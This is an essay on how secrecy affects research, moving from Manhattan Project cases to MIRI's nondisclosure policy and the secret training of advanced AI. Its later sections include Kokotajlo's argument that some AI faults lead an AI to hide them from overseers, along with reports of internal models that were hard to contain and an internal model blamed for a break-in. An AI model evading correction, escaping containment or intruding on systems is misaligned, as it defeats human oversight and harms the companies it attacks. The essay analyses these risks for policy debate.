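Richard Feynman, who worked at Los Alamos as a young physicist, gave two examples of secrecy harming the project in a 1975 lecture, *Los Alamos from Below*. In one, army technicians ran long calculations on punched-card machines without knowing what the numbers were for, and finished three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission to tell them, they started working at night and inventing better methods, and finished nine problems in three months. Their rate had risen ninefold, though Feynman had also just taken charge of the group, so the information may not explain all of the increase.

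His other, more alarming example was the uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the staff did not know how the bomb worked. The Army knew roughly how much purified uranium a bomb needed and believed that the plant would never hold that much in one place. But water slows neutrons, which makes them far better at splitting uranium, so a much smaller amount dissolved in water could start a chain reaction. A visitor from Los Alamos noticed workers moving such a solution. The Army still wanted to keep the physics from the staff, until Los Alamos refused to take responsibility for the plant's safety unless somebody explained it to them. Feynman did, and the engineers redesigned the plant.

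### Szilard's eighteen months

Szilard blamed compartments for a much bigger loss. After the war he told a congressional committee that Americans could have realised eighteen months earlier that they could make enough uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits most readily, for a bomb. He said they had failed to put two and two together because "the two two's were in a different compartment".

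*Proposed Conversation with Bush* (Szilard, 1944), a wartime memo, sets out complaints for Vannevar Bush, the official in charge of American military research. From autumn 1940, administrators stopped groups working on related problems from exchanging views freely. At Columbia, Szilard and Fermi were studying how uranium splits, while Harold Urey was studying how to separate its forms. Neither group saw that a fairly small amount of separated uranium would be enough for a bomb. A few British physicists, who could discuss both subjects, did see it, and the British government told the Americans in mid-1941.

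In *Narratives of Manhattan Project secrecy*, Wellerstein (2013) treats "secrecy is counterproductive" as one of several stock stories about the project, and notes that Szilard and his allies pushed it very hard in late 1945. They were campaigning against military control of atomic research at the time, which is a reason to treat the claim with caution. But Szilard had already made it in the memo of February 1944, so he did not invent it for that campaign.

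The dates are a bigger problem for his argument. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls worked out the small bomb in Britain in spring 1940, before the American restrictions began. By the time the restrictions came, American physicists had been free to combine the same ideas for well over a year and had not done so. And if the British told the Americans about it in mid-1941, the restrictions explain only about nine months of ignorance.

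Some of the delay has a rival explanation. Wellerstein told Grace (2014), in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, that the chair of the American uranium committee received the British report and did not share it. The American programme sped up only after a British visitor came to find out what had happened to the report and convinced Bush and others. The chair's failure to share it is arguably a cost of secrecy too, but no rule about compartments required it.

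In his memo, Szilard also blames a lack of money, bad management and the influence of the chemical company du Pont. According to Goldberg's *Groves and the Scientists* (1995), Groves understood that science was only part of the project. Enriching uranium alone took well over half of the money, by Wellerstein's account. Late in 1942, Bush expected bomb production to start around the beginning of 1945, and the first bombs were ready that July. Secrecy may explain part of this delay of about six months, but the delay doesn't show how fast a more open project would have been. Compartments clearly slowed parts of the work, but Szilard's guess of eighteen months is probably too high.

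### Who found out and who did not

Wellerstein (2015) points out in *Why spy?* that Groves's security officers caught no spies at Los Alamos, even though they listened to telephone calls and read people's mail. There were at least three spies there. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee who came with the British team, gave the Soviet Union a lot of information about the bomb's design because he believed in communism. Theodore Hall, the youngest scientist there, was 19 when he decided to pass on secrets. Decades later he said he had been thinking of the balance of power.

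Compartments could keep little from Fuchs, because his job was to work on the design. Groves could have replied that open discussion gave spies more to report, and he was probably right about spies in less central jobs. It is unclear how much the spies mattered. Wellerstein leans towards thinking the Soviet Union would have had a bomb at about the same time without them, because its main difficulties were finding uranium and committing enough resources.

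The secrecy worked better against Americans. The project's leaders worried that elected politicians might decide the project was a waste of money and stop funding it. According to Shapin, Groves counted seven members of Congress who had been told about the bomb as the project neared success. Harry Truman, the vice-president, learned of it only after he became president in April 1945. When he mentioned a terrible new weapon to Stalin that summer, Stalin seemed unimpressed, probably because he already knew about it.

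### The 1946 law and the fusion papers

Days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the US government published Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, an official history of the atomic bomb project. It left out much of what was needed to build a bomb, but physicists who had worked on the project learned from it what colleagues in other specialities had done.

In 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which restricted "all data concerning the manufacture or utilisation of atomic weapons", along with data on nuclear fuel and its use for power. The law applied no matter who had produced the information or where, so people later called such knowledge "born secret". Anyone who passed it on to harm the United States or help another country could face life in prison or execution. Scientists had warned politicians that sweeping secrecy would damage American weapons work.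 Vannevar Bush had told Truman in 1945 that the country could not keep its science from Russia without also keeping it from most American scientists. The law also shut out Britain, whose physicists had helped build the bomb. Britain developed its own and tested it in 1952.

Mistakes continued inside the secret programme. In March 1954 American designers expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to release the energy of five or six million tons of TNT. The explosion was about two and a half times as powerful as that because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute little. Its fallout sickened people in the Marshall Islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. A larger group of reviewers might have questioned the assumption, though nobody has shown that they would have.

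For much of the 1950s, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union each worked in secret on controlled fusion, which aims to generate power by joining light atoms. In 1958 all three presented their research at a conference in Geneva. An American physicist recalls in Inference that the Russians turned out to have more to teach the Americans than the other way round.

Closer cooperation took another ten years. In 1968 Soviet researchers reported that their tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that uses magnets to hold hot gas in place, had reached about ten million degrees. Many Western physicists doubted the figure. A British team took its own laser equipment to Moscow and confirmed the temperature in 1969. American laboratories soon began building tokamaks. ITER, the large reactor that Russia, the United States, the European Union, China and others are building together in France, is also a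 tokamak.

Secrecy had therefore kept American physicists away from people who were ahead of them in some respects. But openness about fusion carried unusually little risk, because the machines had few uses as weapons and nobody was close to a working power station.

### An AI safety institute stops publishing

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, studied how to keep very advanced AI under human control. In November 2018 its director, Nate Soares, announced in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Staff would keep most new results private unless they explicitly decided to publish them, usually because they expected publication to improve safety.

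Soares favored secrecy partly because a clearer theory of how intelligent systems work might help other people build more capable AI. Researchers who worried about this tended to avoid promising ideas, and he thought they would think more freely if they did not have to consider the effects of publication. Explaining unfinished ideas to outsiders also took time. Soares therefore expected secrecy to speed up the work, while Szilard thought it had slowed his down. The two positions are compatible, because Szilard objected to secrecy between colleagues and Soares was mainly concerned about outside readers.

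Two years later, in *2020 Updates and Strategy*, the institute reported limited progress on the research its leaders had been most excited about and said it was considering a change of strategy. By early 2024, it was prioritizing policy and public communication over technical research.

MIRI also kept colleagues from knowing about one another's work, according to Jessica Taylor, a former researcher who left in 2017, before the announcement. In a 2021 essay, *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, she wrote that managers had told researchers not even to ask one another what they were working on, because the answer might reveal that a secret project existed. Researchers were supposed to discuss their work with an executive, who could connect people with similar projects. She thought the secrecy contributed to a climate of fear. Others who knew the institute disputed parts of her account.

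The case is weak evidence of how secrecy affects the speed of research, since the problem was very hard and nobody knows what MIRI would have achieved by publishing everything. Some of its staff also continued to publish. Secrecy more clearly limited outside scrutiny. Donors and other researchers could not tell whether the private work had failed because the problem was too difficult or because a small group had shared a mistaken idea.

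### Kokotajlo's argument against training AGI in secret

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, used to think that openness about AGI would be bad for humanity because it would cause a race. In the group's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), he explains why he changed his mind.

1. A company that builds AGI will probably keep it secret for months while using it to build even better systems. It will fear a public backlash, faster competitors and government intervention. He guessed that companies already announced new capabilities three to nine months after first achieving them.
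2. Only a few dozen people will then be checking whether the AI is trustworthy. A similarly small group, made up of the company's leaders and some government officials, will decide which warnings to take seriously. They will hesitate to consult outside experts, because each one could leak.
3. Some faults make an AI try to stop people from noticing and fixing them. If the AI is more capable than its overseers and has wide access to their systems, missing even one such fault could be catastrophic. A small group in a hurry, with every reason to believe that it has not taken huge risks, will probably miss one.
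4. If the AI does work as intended, the same few people will have unprecedented power. Even well-meaning people might misuse it, for example to avoid a trial for reckless decisions they made earlier.
5. Secrecy gains little in return. Competitors will race about as hard as they can anyway, and the Chinese government will find out through spying. Kokotajlo points out that the Manhattan Project kept its secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

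He wants companies to keep the weights private but to report their best internal test results and publish a safety case, which is a detailed argument that a system is safe enough to use. He also wants them to give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to the models the companies use internally, and to let employees criticise the safety case in public. He accepts that some bad actors would learn things sooner, but thinks 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower would go into checking for danger.

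The fifth step is the easiest to doubt. Competitors who are already working as hard as they can may still not know which approach works. Publishing internal results would give them hints like the one they got from o1-preview, but earlier. It could also lead companies to take more risks, as knowledge of rivals' capabilities usually did in the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. And each of ten thousand researchers would have an account that somebody could steal or use for distillation.

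Someone who accepts these objections could still agree with Kokotajlo about the danger but prefer a smaller remedy. A company could let a few independent experts examine everything and publish only their conclusions. Reviewers' experience may matter more than their number, as it seemed to in Chromium. This is a good reply to the third step but not to the fourth, because even if a few experts can tell whether an AI is safe, they cannot decide for the public what its owners may use it for.

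### The models nobody outside can use

By late 2026, the gap between internal and public models had become a practical problem. On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release the strongest models safely. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

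The July break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI blamed mainly on an internal model, supports Anthropic's point. Not releasing the model had kept it away from criminals but had not protected other companies from it.

Six days after the Axios report, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. The pause in releases should reduce misuse by customers, but it also prolongs the period when only Anthropic's staff and the few outsiders it admits can find out what its newest models do.

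Few people outside these companies can check such models. The assessors who now work inside both companies can examine some of them, but only under agreements with the companies. The federal government's voluntary tests take place before a wider release, and an internal model may never be released more widely. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to send the state's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. But the public has no right to see the summaries, and officials who read them cannot test the models. The public still learns about internal models mainly from employees who talk to journalists, and readers have little way to check what those employees say.

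### Slower work, undetected error and lost accountability

There is good evidence that restricting what colleagues can tell each other slows work down, including the cases of Feynman's technicians and Condon's resignation, but nobody has reliably measured the total loss. A project can avoid much of this loss by doing as Los Alamos did and letting its researchers talk freely with each other but not with outsiders. It then mainly loses outsiders' help, which matters more when they know something the project does not, as the Soviet fusion researchers did. But each employee also knows more and can leak more.

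Undetected error could be the most serious harm secrecy does to an AI project, because a hidden fault in a very capable system might do enormous damage. This harm is also the hardest to prove. The best example is Oak Ridge, where secrecy kept the workers ignorant of a danger that an informed visitor recognised. But nobody can count the errors that a secret project never found, and open projects also miss serious faults, such as Heartbleed. No study has compared secret and open teams doing the same dangerous work.

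The evidence is strongest for lost accountability. The vice-president and almost all of Congress did not know about the Manhattan Project, and historians can establish this without guessing how an open project would have gone. It is harder to say whether their ignorance led to worse decisions. Congress might have cancelled the bomb, and people still disagree about whether that would have been good. Free discussion inside a laboratory does not make it more accountable to outsiders. A company could do that without publishing its models' weights by telling the public what its internal models can do, who may use them and for what, and which staff warnings it has overruled.
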